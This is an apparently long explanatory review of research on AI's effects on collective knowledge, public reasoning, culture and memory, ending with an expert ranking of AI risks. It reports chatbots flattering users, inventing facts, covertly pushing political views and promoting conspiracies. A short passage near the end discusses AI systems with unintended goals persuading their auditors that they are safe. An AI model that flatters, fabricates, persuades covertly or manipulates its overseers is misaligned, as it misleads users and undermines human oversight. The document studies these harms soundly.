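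In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will make people forgetful, and people later had similar fears about printing and the internet. Those false alarms are a reason to be sceptical that AI will reduce what people collectively know. But they are an imperfect precedent, because AI can do the reasoning for its user, while a book stores reasoning that somebody has already done.

A student who learns less from writing an essay barely reduces the shared stock of knowledge, since few student essays contain anything new. The loss comes later, if that student never becomes able to make discoveries or teach the next generation. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the collapse model leaves out experts who already do this. Everyone in the model is the same kind of learner, working for a private payoff, whereas real communities also have older people who maintain and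 pass on knowledge because it is their job or because they care about those who come after them. AI advice doesn't remove these reasons, and even a small, steady contribution from these people would keep the stock from reaching zero.

This is a good objection to the extreme result, but today's experts learned by handling ordinary cases when they were young. If AI handles those cases and firms hire fewer beginners, as the American payroll data suggest, in thirty years there will be fewer experienced people to pass on what they know. Robbins's solution works for one generation. After that, it depends on employers and universities continuing to train people whose work they don't immediately need.

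### What if AI makes the discoveries?

The most doubtful assumption in the basic model is that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, has already given biologists many results that anyone can use. In mathematics, AI helped to resolve the Navier–Stokes problem, as the Federal Reserve review noted. *The two spheres of knowledge production* (Pearce, 2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao describing AI systems that work through hundreds of problems at a time. A new theorem is general knowledge because it is true for everyone and never goes out of date.

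Acemoglu and colleagues consider this possibility in an extension, where AI generates data that add an amount $s$ to the stock in each period:

$$\frac{1}{X'} = \frac{1}{X + C + s} + \Sigma^2$$

If $s$ is above zero, the stock can no longer vanish. If people in the earlier example contribute nothing and AI adds 1, a fifth of what people used to add, the stock settles at 2.70 and general judgements are still right about 90% of the time. If AI adds 5 instead, the stock stays at 5.

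More accurate advice still lowers the stock in this extension, but only because $s$ stays fixed while the advice improves. That assumption is unrealistic, since the same advances in AI have improved both. Kallel and El Louadi let AI's contribution rise with its accuracy, and find that the stock can then grow if AI adds more than people's contributions fall. Acemoglu and colleagues also examine AI that gets better at pooling human knowledge as its advice improves. They find that general knowledge still disappears in the limit if the pooling improves too slowly.

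AI is best placed to make discoveries in mathematics, because a computer can check a proof. Acemoglu and colleagues make the same exception for games and the search for faster algorithms, but where checking is slow or expensive, they think AI is more likely to recycle its own output than to add knowledge. An AI system can propose a thousand drugs overnight, but someone still has to give them to patients and wait for the results. It would also struggle to find out whether a retraining scheme works in Ohio unless someone there collected the data. The assumption that AI adds no general knowledge is therefore wrong for mathematics and increasingly wrong for biology, but much closer to the truth for many social and local questions.

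The stock equation also leaves out whether anyone understands the knowledge. A proof that no human can follow counts as much as one that every undergraduate learns. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that this difference matters. People can have good reason to trust a reliable source without understanding why its answers are true, but if a whole community does this, fewer of its members can judge the answers for themselves. AI could increase the knowledge available to people while reducing how much of it they understand.

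Tao's worry shows how both could happen in mathematics. Mathematicians used to share lists of open problems to inspire students, as Paul Erdős did. Tao says they are now reluctant to, "because someone with an AI prompt will just snag it" before a student can learn from it. The problem gets solved sooner, but the field may end up with fewer mathematicians who can check later results. The collapse model omits this effect because it assumes that AI reduces people's effort but not their willingness to share.

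### Is a loss of knowledge reversible?

A serious loss of general knowledge could harm almost everything people do, including their attempts to manage AI. It could also be hard to notice, because the advice each person gets would seem to be improving. These are the best reasons to rank this risk highly. But nobody has estimated the probability of knowledge collapse, and the evidence so far comes mostly from one website and a few small studies.

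A loss of collective knowledge also seems much easier to recover from than extinction. In the model, people start learning again if they lose access to AI advice, and the stock of knowledge rebuilds unless it has fallen below a tipping point. Real communities also have libraries and recordings, and a later generation could relearn a good deal from them. Skills that people learn mainly by working beside an expert would be harder to recover.

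Acemoglu and colleagues propose that regulators make personalised AI advice less accurate by adding random noise. Regulators would first suppress the advice completely until people had rebuilt a safe stock of general knowledge, then allow it with a permanent cap on its accuracy. If the stock was already high enough, they could skip the suppression.

This policy looks better in the model than it would in practice. Acemoglu and colleagues judge it by average welfare over an unlimited future, so harm done during a temporary ban doesn't affect the result, however many patients get worse treatment. Kallel and El Louadi add that no developer wants to make its own product worse, and that governments would struggle to agree on a cap or check that others obeyed it. They think limits are more realistic within particular professions, some of which already regulate how people give advice.

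Pooling more of what people learn has none of these drawbacks, and it helps even if collapse was never likely. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) recommends public forums, professional networks and open repositories. AI could make these cheaper to run. After helping to fix a bug, an assistant could draft a public explanation for the programmer to check and post. Other people would still have to test the explanation and correct it. Fetzer, in *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*, argues that markets pay too little for this kind of checking and that public institutions should reward it.

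## Does AI weaken public reasoning and agreement on facts?

To use its knowledge well, a society needs voters, journalists and officials who can tell sound claims from unsound ones and settle enough of their disagreements to act. AI could make this harder in four ways. Chatbots state errors confidently, and they flatter people's existing beliefs. Governments, companies and campaigns can use chatbots to persuade millions of people at once. And when anybody can fake a recording, people may stop trusting genuine ones.

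### How often do chatbots guess?

A language model that doesn't know a fact may make one up, which researchers call hallucination. The usual way of grading models encourages this. If a question has four possible answers and wrong answers aren't penalized, a blind guess scores a quarter of a mark on average, while "I don't know" scores nothing. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, blamed every major test for this problem. In its own test, AA-Omniscience, a wrong answer loses as many marks as a right one gains, so the same guess would lose half a mark on average.

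The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to get right. The firm reported rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort in November. The gap suggests that developers have a good deal of control over how much their models guess.

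A model with a high rate can still give mostly correct answers. Claude Fable 5.2, which has the best overall score, gets 79% of the questions right. Its score of 67 implies about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions, so it guesses on more than half of the 21 it can't answer. Roughly one in eight of the answers it gives is wrong, and a user may have no way to tell which.

The figure also depends heavily on the test. OpenAI first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% in its launch post for an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, and changed it to 2% within hours, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026).

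Chatbots have also done badly on the news. In a 2025 study for the European Broadcasting Union, journalists from 22 public broadcasters graded more than 3,000 answers from four AI assistants and found significant problems in 45% of them, as ASIS International's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust* reports. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) found that ten leading tools repeated false claims about the news 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. Today's models may do better. But these errors are hard to correct, because fact-checking often assumes that someone is trying to mislead people, as *New sources of inaccuracy* points out. Two people who ask the same question may also get different errors, so fact-checkers can't correct them all by debunking one rumour.

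### Does flattery drive people apart?

Chatbots tend to take their users' side, which researchers call sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving someone or breaking the law. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single exchange with a flattering model made people more certain that they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair it. Participants also preferred the flattering models, which gives companies a reason to keep them that way.

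A chatbot that flatters people can mislead them using only true statements. Suppose someone who suspects that a vaccine causes headaches asks a chatbot for examples, and it finds ten real cases. Among millions of vaccinated people, there would be ten such cases whether or not the vaccine was to blame, but the person comes away convinced. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows mathematically how even a rational person can become very sure of a belief this way, with little real evidence for it.

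In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found that talking to a chatbot brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together, even though the chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. The experiment covered 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of decision, such as how to invest money, how much to give away, and whether to support a policy. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot or decided without one. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% expected the chatbot to push choices further apart.

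These findings are compatible because the experiments made different comparisons. The study of personal conflicts compared flattering chatbots with less flattering ones, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a chatbot with no chatbot. A flattering adviser can still mention something its user hadn't considered. When Conlon and Schwardmann made their chatbot more flattering, it did less to bring people together, but it still didn't drive them apart.

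Most of these decisions were economic, and people may want reassurance more when they talk about politics. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports experiments on four political topics with 3,285 people. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, standard models had no effect on attitudes in these experiments, though deliberately flattering ones sometimes did. The danger therefore depends a good deal on whether companies make their chatbots more flattering.

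### How persuasive are chatbots, and how accurate?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest experiments on AI persuasion, with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for about nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. The conversations shifted ratings by 9.4 points on average, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions shifted them by an estimated 15.9 points.

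Tailoring AI's arguments to each voter's personality, which many people worry about, added less than half a point to their persuasive effect. Facts and evidence were the most persuasive. Models told to supply a lot of information were 27% more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as possible.

The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to supply information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive setups, models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30%, or 6.6 claims, were inaccurate. Across all setups, they made an average of about six checkable claims per conversation, of which 16%, or 0.9 claims, were inaccurate.

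The false claims don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to invent facts, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The inaccuracy more likely arises because a model trying to produce many claims starts to run out of true ones. If so, developers could make chatbots more accurate without making them much less persuasive. But they can't rely on users to demand greater accuracy. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of only 0.05 between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

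That study compared AI with people who argue professionally or competitively. The 56 elite debaters included four world champions, and they chose the issues, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still shifted people's views 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Its advantage disappeared when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person, which suggests that AI is more persuasive mainly because it supplies more information.

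Five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

Support for candidates seems harder to shift than opinions on policy. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment, published in *Nature*, with more than 2,000 participants. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her after about six minutes. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the result may not carry over to a real campaign (Nature Asia, 2025).

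### Does this work outside experiments?

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what would happen if a company secretly told its chatbot to promote a political view. They built a chatbot that 3,160 registered American voters used for a month. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version that looked for natural chances to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Others kept the ordinary version, and some of these had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

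Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. If the question had been on a ballot, the hidden campaign would have shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The hidden campaign's true effect could easily be zero.

One reason is that the chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants in that group never encountered it. Those who did shifted their views by only about 0.07 standard deviations, probably because a passing remark is less persuasive than a full argument. The campaign also hurt the provider, since participants in that group rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

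A determined company might shift opinions more than Velez and colleagues did, because it could train a model to persuade, whereas they changed only the chatbot's instructions. But they chose an issue on which opinions should be easy to move, and they expect smaller effects in a prominent election. The shift they found is comparable to the effect of campaign advertisements on how much people like a candidate. An effect of that size could still decide a very close race, such as Georgia in 2020, which Joe Biden won by about a quarter of a percentage point. On this evidence, a biased chatbot would work like a new form of political advertising with a large audience, but would not let a company control how people vote.

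This experiment didn't test false election stories, but AI-written falsehoods face the same obstacles, since people have to come across them and believe them. Few people ask chatbots about politics on any given day. In one week of September 2026, elections and voting made up about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude. Chatbots can also inform voters. In the week before Britain's 2024 election, up to 13% of eligible voters used one to look up something relevant to their choice. In randomised trials, a conversation with a chatbot improved people's political knowledge as much as searching the web did.

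### What if any recording could be fake?

Fakes can do harm even when they fool nobody. Suppose voters think there is a 10% chance that a minister took a bribe. If the minister did, there is a 50% chance that a genuine recording will surface. If not, there is a 0.5% chance that a fake one will. A voter who sees a recording should then be about 92% sure that the minister is guilty. If fakes become so common that one surfaces in 10% of cases where the minister is innocent, the same recording justifies only about 36% confidence. The voter reasons correctly in both cases, but the spread of fakes makes it easier for corrupt ministers to escape blame.

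The liar's dividend is the advantage politicians gain by dismissing true stories as fake. In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025) tested it in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants saw reports of political scandals, and some then saw the politician dismiss the story as misinformation. The denials won back support when the report was in writing, but were largely ineffective against video, and they didn't reduce general trust in the media. This is reassuring, but the researchers ran the experiments before convincing AI video was cheap, so denials may now work better against video.

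People who ask a chatbot whether something is genuine can end up more misinformed. In 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact routinely asked leading models about claims it was checking. Some models identified AI-generated political banners as real and wrongly placed footage in Iran or Israel. These examples don't show how often such errors happen.

### Can chatbots improve public debate?

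Conspiracy theories are a hard test of whether evidence can change beliefs, because people who believe them often distrust official sources. In earlier trials, participants described a theory they believed and their reasons, a chatbot answered those reasons, and belief fell by an unusually large amount. To find out why, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026, *Just the Facts*) removed possible causes one at a time in two experiments with 2,193 American adults. The method still worked when they revealed the AI's aim, presented the exchange as a debate, halved the length of the AI's answers or replaced the conversation with a single message. It became much less effective only when they told the AI not to use facts or arguments. People with very mistaken beliefs can therefore still respond to evidence, at least if it addresses their own reasons.

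Chatbots can also spread conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a theory and had a model argue for or against it. The table shows how far belief moved on a 0-to-100 scale in three of their experiments.

| Model | AI argues against the theory | AI argues for it |
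|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | −12.1 | +13.6 |
| Standard GPT-4o | −12.9 | +11.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o with instructions to be truthful | −11.0 | +4.6 |

Truth had no clear advantage over falsehood until the researchers instructed the model to be accurate. After a later correction by the AI, people believed the conspiracy theory less than they had at the start. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote conspiracies. Developers can therefore do a lot to make their own chatbots favour the truth, but their safeguards don't stop a propagandist who uses a downloadable model and never sends a correction.

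AI may also help people who disagree find common ground. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built a system that reads each group member's opinion, drafts a joint statement that the whole group might accept, and revises it after hearing their criticisms. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. But a group can agree on something false, so this method seems most useful when people share the relevant facts and differ about what to do.

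### Should public reasoning come first?

The argument for putting this risk first is that people need sound public reasoning to deal with all the others. Voters who can't agree on whether AI is destroying jobs are unlikely to agree on a tax to compensate people who lose work. A government that can't tell a real warning about a dangerous model from a company's marketing may act too late. Argyle argues in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* that persuasion can serve democracy only if people can consider reliable information about many positions.

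People might also fail to notice the damage, because they need good judgement to see that their judgement is getting worse. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, call the danger "Epistemia", a condition in which fluent text makes people feel they know something without having judged it. The experiments provide some support, since people whom AI had talked into a conspiracy theory came to trust AI more, by about half a point on a seven-point scale. Their trust rose slightly more than the trust of people whom AI had talked out of one.

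But investigators may find a harm that individuals miss. Journalists found the errors in the news answers, and researchers found the false claims in the persuasion experiments. An outside auditor could also find a biased chatbot by asking it the same questions every month. The damage would stay hidden only if journalists, researchers and auditors all missed it too. If no evidence could ever reveal the harm, we couldn't distinguish it from no harm at all and would have no basis for ranking it.

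#### Was public reasoning better before?

People have often believed false things without AI playing a part. In August 2003, 69% of Americans told a *Washington Post* poll that Saddam Hussein had probably been involved in the attacks of 11 September 2001. Societies have also handled serious risks without much general agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together to eradicate smallpox during the Cold War. They had to agree on how the disease spread and how to vaccinate people against it, but on little else. A divided society can therefore still manage some other risks. Division probably does more harm when the solution needs lasting public support, as a tax or a long pause in AI development would.

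Researchers could test whether public reasoning is declining by asking people the same factual questions every year and checking whether wrong answers become more common and whether political opponents' answers drift apart. They could also ask people to tell genuine recordings from fake ones. They would have to count genuine recordings called fake as well as fakes called genuine, since someone who calls everything fake will catch every fake. Surveys of trust are a poor substitute, because losing trust in an unreliable source is an improvement. Researchers would need more long experiments like that of Velez and colleagues to find out whether AI is the cause.

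People can also appear to agree when they mean different things. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) warn in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* that models may settle the meaning of disputed terms differently for different groups. Two people might both tell a pollster that platforms should remove "hate speech" while relying on assistants that define it in incompatible ways.

#### Priority or only importance?

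The argument shows that public reasoning is important, but not that it should come first. As with extinction, whether to spend the next dollar on it depends on how much harm that dollar would prevent, including the harm that poor public reasoning does by making other risks worse.

If poor public reasoning raises the risk of extinction from 1% to 1.1%, it adds 8.2 million expected deaths, counting only people alive today. A programme that reversed a tenth of that increase would save 820,000 lives in expectation, while a safety project that directly lowered the risk from 1.1% to 1% would save ten times as many. For the same money, the reasoning programme would be the better choice only if it also did a great deal of good elsewhere. It might, because better public reasoning would also help with pandemics, unemployment and war. But nobody has measured how much it would help, and the best field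 experiment so far found a small effect on people's views.

Persuasion could matter more for extinction risk if AI used it on the few people with power over it. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that systems with unintended goals could influence their auditors. If a system could convince a few dozen engineers and officials that it was safe, it would not need to mislead the public. Developers could reduce this danger without first improving public debate, by making auditors rely on logs and independent tests instead of what the system says about itself.

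## What could AI do to culture and collective memory?

Millions of people now get ideas and wording from a handful of AI models, so their work could become more alike, which researchers call homogenisation. This matters because a culture needs people who do things differently, even though agreement helps a society settle facts and pass laws. Later models may also learn from text that earlier models wrote, and rare words and unusual ideas easily drop out in the process. AI could also change collective memory if people learn about the past mainly from generated answers and pictures instead of archives, museums and relatives.

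### Better stories, but more alike

In the best-known experiment on variety, reported in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story. Some wrote alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one opening idea, and others could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories. Access to five ideas raised the ratings for novelty by 8.1% and for usefulness (roughly, how publishable a story was) by 9%, and the least inventive writers gained most.

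The stories written with access to AI were also closer to their group's average, by 0.7 to 0.9 points on a 100-point scale of similarity. The unaided stories spanned only about eight points, so the shift was 9–11% of their range. Asking for ideas helped each writer but left readers with a narrower set of stories. *Epitome* (2025) reports a similar result from repeating the experiment in Chinese.

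*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled the studies available by May 2025. People working with AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on creativity than people working without it, but the variety of their ideas was 0.86 standard deviations lower. A typical AI-assisted piece would be less distinctive than about four in five unaided ones. The difference in variety is based on only six experiments, and it shrinks to 0.66 when the most extreme one is left out.

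These experiments may exaggerate the problem if participants take the first suggestion to finish quickly. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) let people chat freely with a newer model while writing stories or product pitches, and paid some of them for originality. The AI's first drafts were very similar to each other, and many of the stories began with "I woke up". People edited out much of this sameness, but their final texts were still significantly more alike than texts written without AI in 19 of 28 tests. Paying for originality made the AI-assisted pitches more varied, but still less varied than pitches written without AI. Participants with more AI experience tended to copy more of the AI's text, so practice may not solve the problem.

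Which part of the work people keep also matters. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which stories passed through a chain of contributors who planned, wrote, reviewed and revised them. All-AI chains produced more creative but less varied stories than all-human chains. Putting one person in charge of the plan restored some variety without lowering the creativity ratings, and the variety lasted through the later AI stages. Having a person revise the drafts also added variety but made the stories less creative.

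Similar differences appear between ways of prompting a model. For *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues collected ideas for products that students might buy for under $50. AI ideas were seven times as likely as human ones to reach the top tenth for buyers' interest, but they were more alike. The table shows how varied each set of ideas was, and a higher score means the ideas have less in common.

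| Where the ideas came from | Variety |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.773 |
| Models from four companies, pooled | 0.763 |
| GPT-4o, told to answer as various random people | 0.757 |
| GPT-4o, many ideas per conversation | 0.679 |
| GPT-4o, one idea per conversation | 0.452 |

GPT-4o's ideas varied least when it gave one per conversation, probably because it couldn't see its earlier suggestions and avoid them. This setup is the closest to thousands of people separately asking once, although real people would phrase their requests differently. Telling the model to make its ideas bolder also reduced variety, partly because it kept adding scents to the products.

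Later models mostly gave more varied ideas than the original GPT-4, but none of those tested matched the students. For fiction, *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) found that newer models did not produce notably more varied texts when the prompts were basic. Prompts with a detailed biography of an imagined author lowered the average similarity of the texts from 0.682 to 0.580.

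### Is it the wording or the ideas?

Outside the laboratory, the clearest change is in style. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the complexity of people's writing varied in Reddit stories, computer science abstracts and American local news. The variation fell in all three after ChatGPT's release, though it was already falling in the abstracts. When the researchers had AI models polish texts written before ChatGPT, the variation shrank by 21–50% while the meaning barely changed.

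In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) examined wording and ideas separately in computer code, using 61,565 entries to contests on Kaggle, where programmers compete to solve the same problem. Many programs need an arbitrary starting number for their random choices, and programmers have long liked 42, a joke from a Douglas Adams novel. Among programs that set such a number, the share using 42 rose from about 42% when ChatGPT came out to 92% in May 2026. Variable names and other routine code also became more alike, but the contestants' approaches to the problems did not.

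Burtch suggests that people's work converges in whatever they leave to the model. A Kaggle contestant chooses the method and lets the AI name the variables, so only the names converge. The product ideas also fit this explanation, because the AI supplied the ideas. When Terwiesch and colleagues had an AI reword all the ideas in one style, 80–90% of the gap in variety remained. But Kaggle contestants have a strong reason to be different, while someone writing a wedding speech may be happy to leave everything to the AI.

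One long record of academic writing shows no lasting convergence. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 14,262 papers from a leading conference on human-computer interaction since 1982. Vocabulary has become more varied in recent years. The papers began to share more phrases in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, but by 2026 the overlap had returned to its historical level. Words typical of AI spiked around 2024 and then faded.

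### When models learn from models

When AI models learn from the output of earlier models, rare things disappear first. Suppose writers have two words for the same object and use the older one 1% of the time. A model that learns from 100 examples has a 37% chance of never seeing the older word. If it doesn't see the word, it won't write it, and a successor trained only on its output can't learn it. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, show that if this continues with no fresh human text, one word always ends up replacing the other, and there is a 99% chance that the older word is the one lost.

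"AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" describes how models degrade when they are trained on the output of earlier models, a process it calls model collapse. Early on, a model loses unusual material, and later its output bears little resemblance to the original data. In one experiment, a small language model was repeatedly retrained on text from its predecessor, and it got worse at predicting real Wikipedia articles. The damage was only minor when a random 10% of the original text was kept in each round.

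Developers can therefore avoid the extreme result if they keep enough human writing in their training data. A more recent review, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), cites a proof that a high enough share of real data keeps models stable. But developers may find it harder to tell which writing is human. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, cite an estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9% of American news articles.

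There is no clear sign yet that this has narrowed the models people use. *Dream machine* (2026) calls the evidence "mixed". *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) found that the variety of factual claims in models' answers has generally been rising.

### Small languages and other people's values

The risk is greater for a language with little text. A thousand machine-written articles make no difference to English, but they could outnumber everything people have put online in a small language. *Losing our Tail, Again* (2025) warns that rare forms could disappear this way both within languages and across them. Something similar has already happened to the Greenlandic edition of Wikipedia, which filled up with poor machine translations by people who didn't speak the language. In 2025, Wikipedia's language committee agreed to close it at its administrator's request.

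Speakers of small languages may also get an outsider's account of their own country. *What and Whose Knowledge?* found that on topics specific to a country, models reflect what people have written in English more than what they have written in the local language. In 2024 Yan Tao and colleagues compared the values expressed by five OpenAI models with surveys from 107 countries and territories, and found them closest to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Telling the newer models to answer as someone from a particular country helped in 71–81% of cases, but few people would think to do that.

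Some of this convergence is older than chatbots, and some of it is welcome. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) tested how well software could identify scientists' native languages from their English. Accuracy has fallen over time, but the largest drop came with better machine translation around 2016, and the further drop since language models arrived was not statistically significant. Scientists who write in a second language may be glad that reviewers can no longer tell.

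### Meeting the past through a chatbot

Historians who disagree about an archived letter can read the same page and check its author and date, but a chatbot may give each person a different answer and can fill gaps in the record with plausible inventions. UNESCO's 2024 report on AI and the Holocaust describes ChatGPT inventing Nazi campaigns to drown Jews in rivers and lakes, and Google's Bard making up quotations from witnesses. That year Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people after it had shown German soldiers of 1943 as Black and Asian.

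In a 2024 test by Peter Turchin and colleagues, based on a large database of past societies, the best of seven models scored 46%, where guessing would score 25%. Today's models would probably do much better, though it is hard to say by how much. Some of them still guess often, and they may not know the details of a village's history.

The media scholar Andrew Hoskins argues that AI can give people a past that nobody ever remembered, a problem that better accuracy would not remove. For example, a chatbot that imitates a dead grandmother will answer questions about subjects she never discussed, and her grandchildren may later be unable to tell its stories from hers.

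Marchal and colleagues imagine AI "archivists" that continually reorganise collections and so influence what later generations can find and read. If such a system ranked records by how often people requested them, a workhouse register that nobody had requested for years would become harder to find, making future requests even less likely. The register would still exist, though, so a later archivist could reverse the damage.

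AI also recovers parts of the past. By early 2024, researchers had used it to read passages from a scroll buried by Vesuvius in AD 79 and too fragile to unroll. In New Zealand, the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media trained speech recognition on recordings from its community, partly to transcribe decades of interviews with native speakers.

### Was Plato right about writing?

Plato's complaint that writing would weaken memory was partly correct. In 1935 Avdo Međedović, a singer in Yugoslavia who couldn't read, dictated an epic of more than 12,000 lines that he composed as he went. Albert Lord, who studied such singers, concluded that the skill died out once they began to think of a song as a fixed text. Still, hardly anyone would give up writing to get that skill back, and the cultures that lost it also gained novels and libraries.

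Printing is a closer comparison for homogenisation, because it spread standard spelling and helped a few dialects displace the rest. People still found new ways to be different, and they may be doing so again. Words that AI overuses have become less common in conference papers, which suggests that writers, or the developers of their tools, avoid a style once it becomes a cliché.

Unlike a printing press, though, a chatbot produces many of the words itself, and one company can change how it writes for hundreds of millions of users overnight. That makes the sameness easier both to impose and to undo, since the developer could train the next model to write with more variety.

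### A language has no price

Languages offer the strongest case for giving cultural harm priority. Suppose the last 1,000 speakers of a language would each pay $10,000 to keep it alive. Together they would pay $10 million, which is what American agencies would pay to prevent one expected death. That sum leaves out everyone who would have spoken the language later, as well as its songs and its names for local plants. A ranking based on money will therefore put the loss of a language near the bottom, however much it matters.

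The loss is also slow to show. If parents stop speaking a language to their children today, it will still have fluent speakers in sixty years, but by then it may be too late to save it. Hebrew became an everyday language again after many centuries, but it had a vast literature and people who had never stopped praying and writing in it, and most endangered languages have far less.

Linguists class about two in five of the world's roughly 7,000 languages as endangered, mostly because of schooling, migration and government policy. A ranking of AI risks should count only the loss that AI adds, which nobody seems to have estimated. Human extinction would also end every language, so anyone who ranks cultural loss first has to argue that it is much more likely than extinction or much easier to prevent. Both are plausible, because languages are already disappearing and recording the remaining speakers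 is cheap.

### How would anyone know that a loss was lasting?

One test is whether variety returns when people stop using AI. In a brainstorming experiment, *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024) found that people who had received AI-generated strategies came up with a narrower range of ideas, both while they had this help and afterwards. *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024) followed 61 students through a seven-day experiment and surveyed them again a month later. Their creative boost disappeared when they lost access to ChatGPT, but their ideas remained more alike. Both studies were small and tested short exposures, and a month is too short to show whether the effect is permanent.

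To measure AI's effect on a whole culture, researchers would need to follow the same communities for decades and compare those that use AI heavily with those that don't. They could count how many children speak a language at home, how many rare words and local stories people under thirty know, and whether people can still trace what they believe about the past to a document or a witness. The records that Kosch, Sourati and Burtch built come closest, but they cover scientific papers, Reddit stories, local news and code, nearly all in English or a programming language. There seems to be nothing comparable for small languages or collective memory, and a baseline from people who grew up without chatbots is getting harder to collect.

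## How do experts and the public rank the risks when asked to compare them?

Harms to jobs, beliefs and languages have no common unit, so researchers have asked people to compare the risks. In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, 272 experts judged how much harm 24 AI risks could do in the five years to late 2030.

### How the Delphi study worked

The researchers invited 826 people, whom they found through conferences, publications, referrals and nominations from participants, and 163 of them took part. The other participants volunteered through a public form or heard about the study through professional networks. Everyone needed two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk. The experts came from 37 countries. More than two-thirds of those who named an employer worked at a university or another research organisation, and nine worked at a leading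 AI company.

The 24 risks are condensed from a catalogue of 1,725 and range from biased hiring software to AI systems that pursue their own goals. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. For example, putting 10 points on "minor", 50 on "substantial", 30 on "severe" and 10 on "catastrophic" gives a mean score of 3.4 out of 5.

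They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", companies and governments add no new protections against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The first round was in September 2025, and two rounds of revision followed in October and November. About four-fifths completed all three rounds.

### What the experts put first

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. These five had the highest mean severity:

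| Risk | Experts who rated it | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe | Chance with mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

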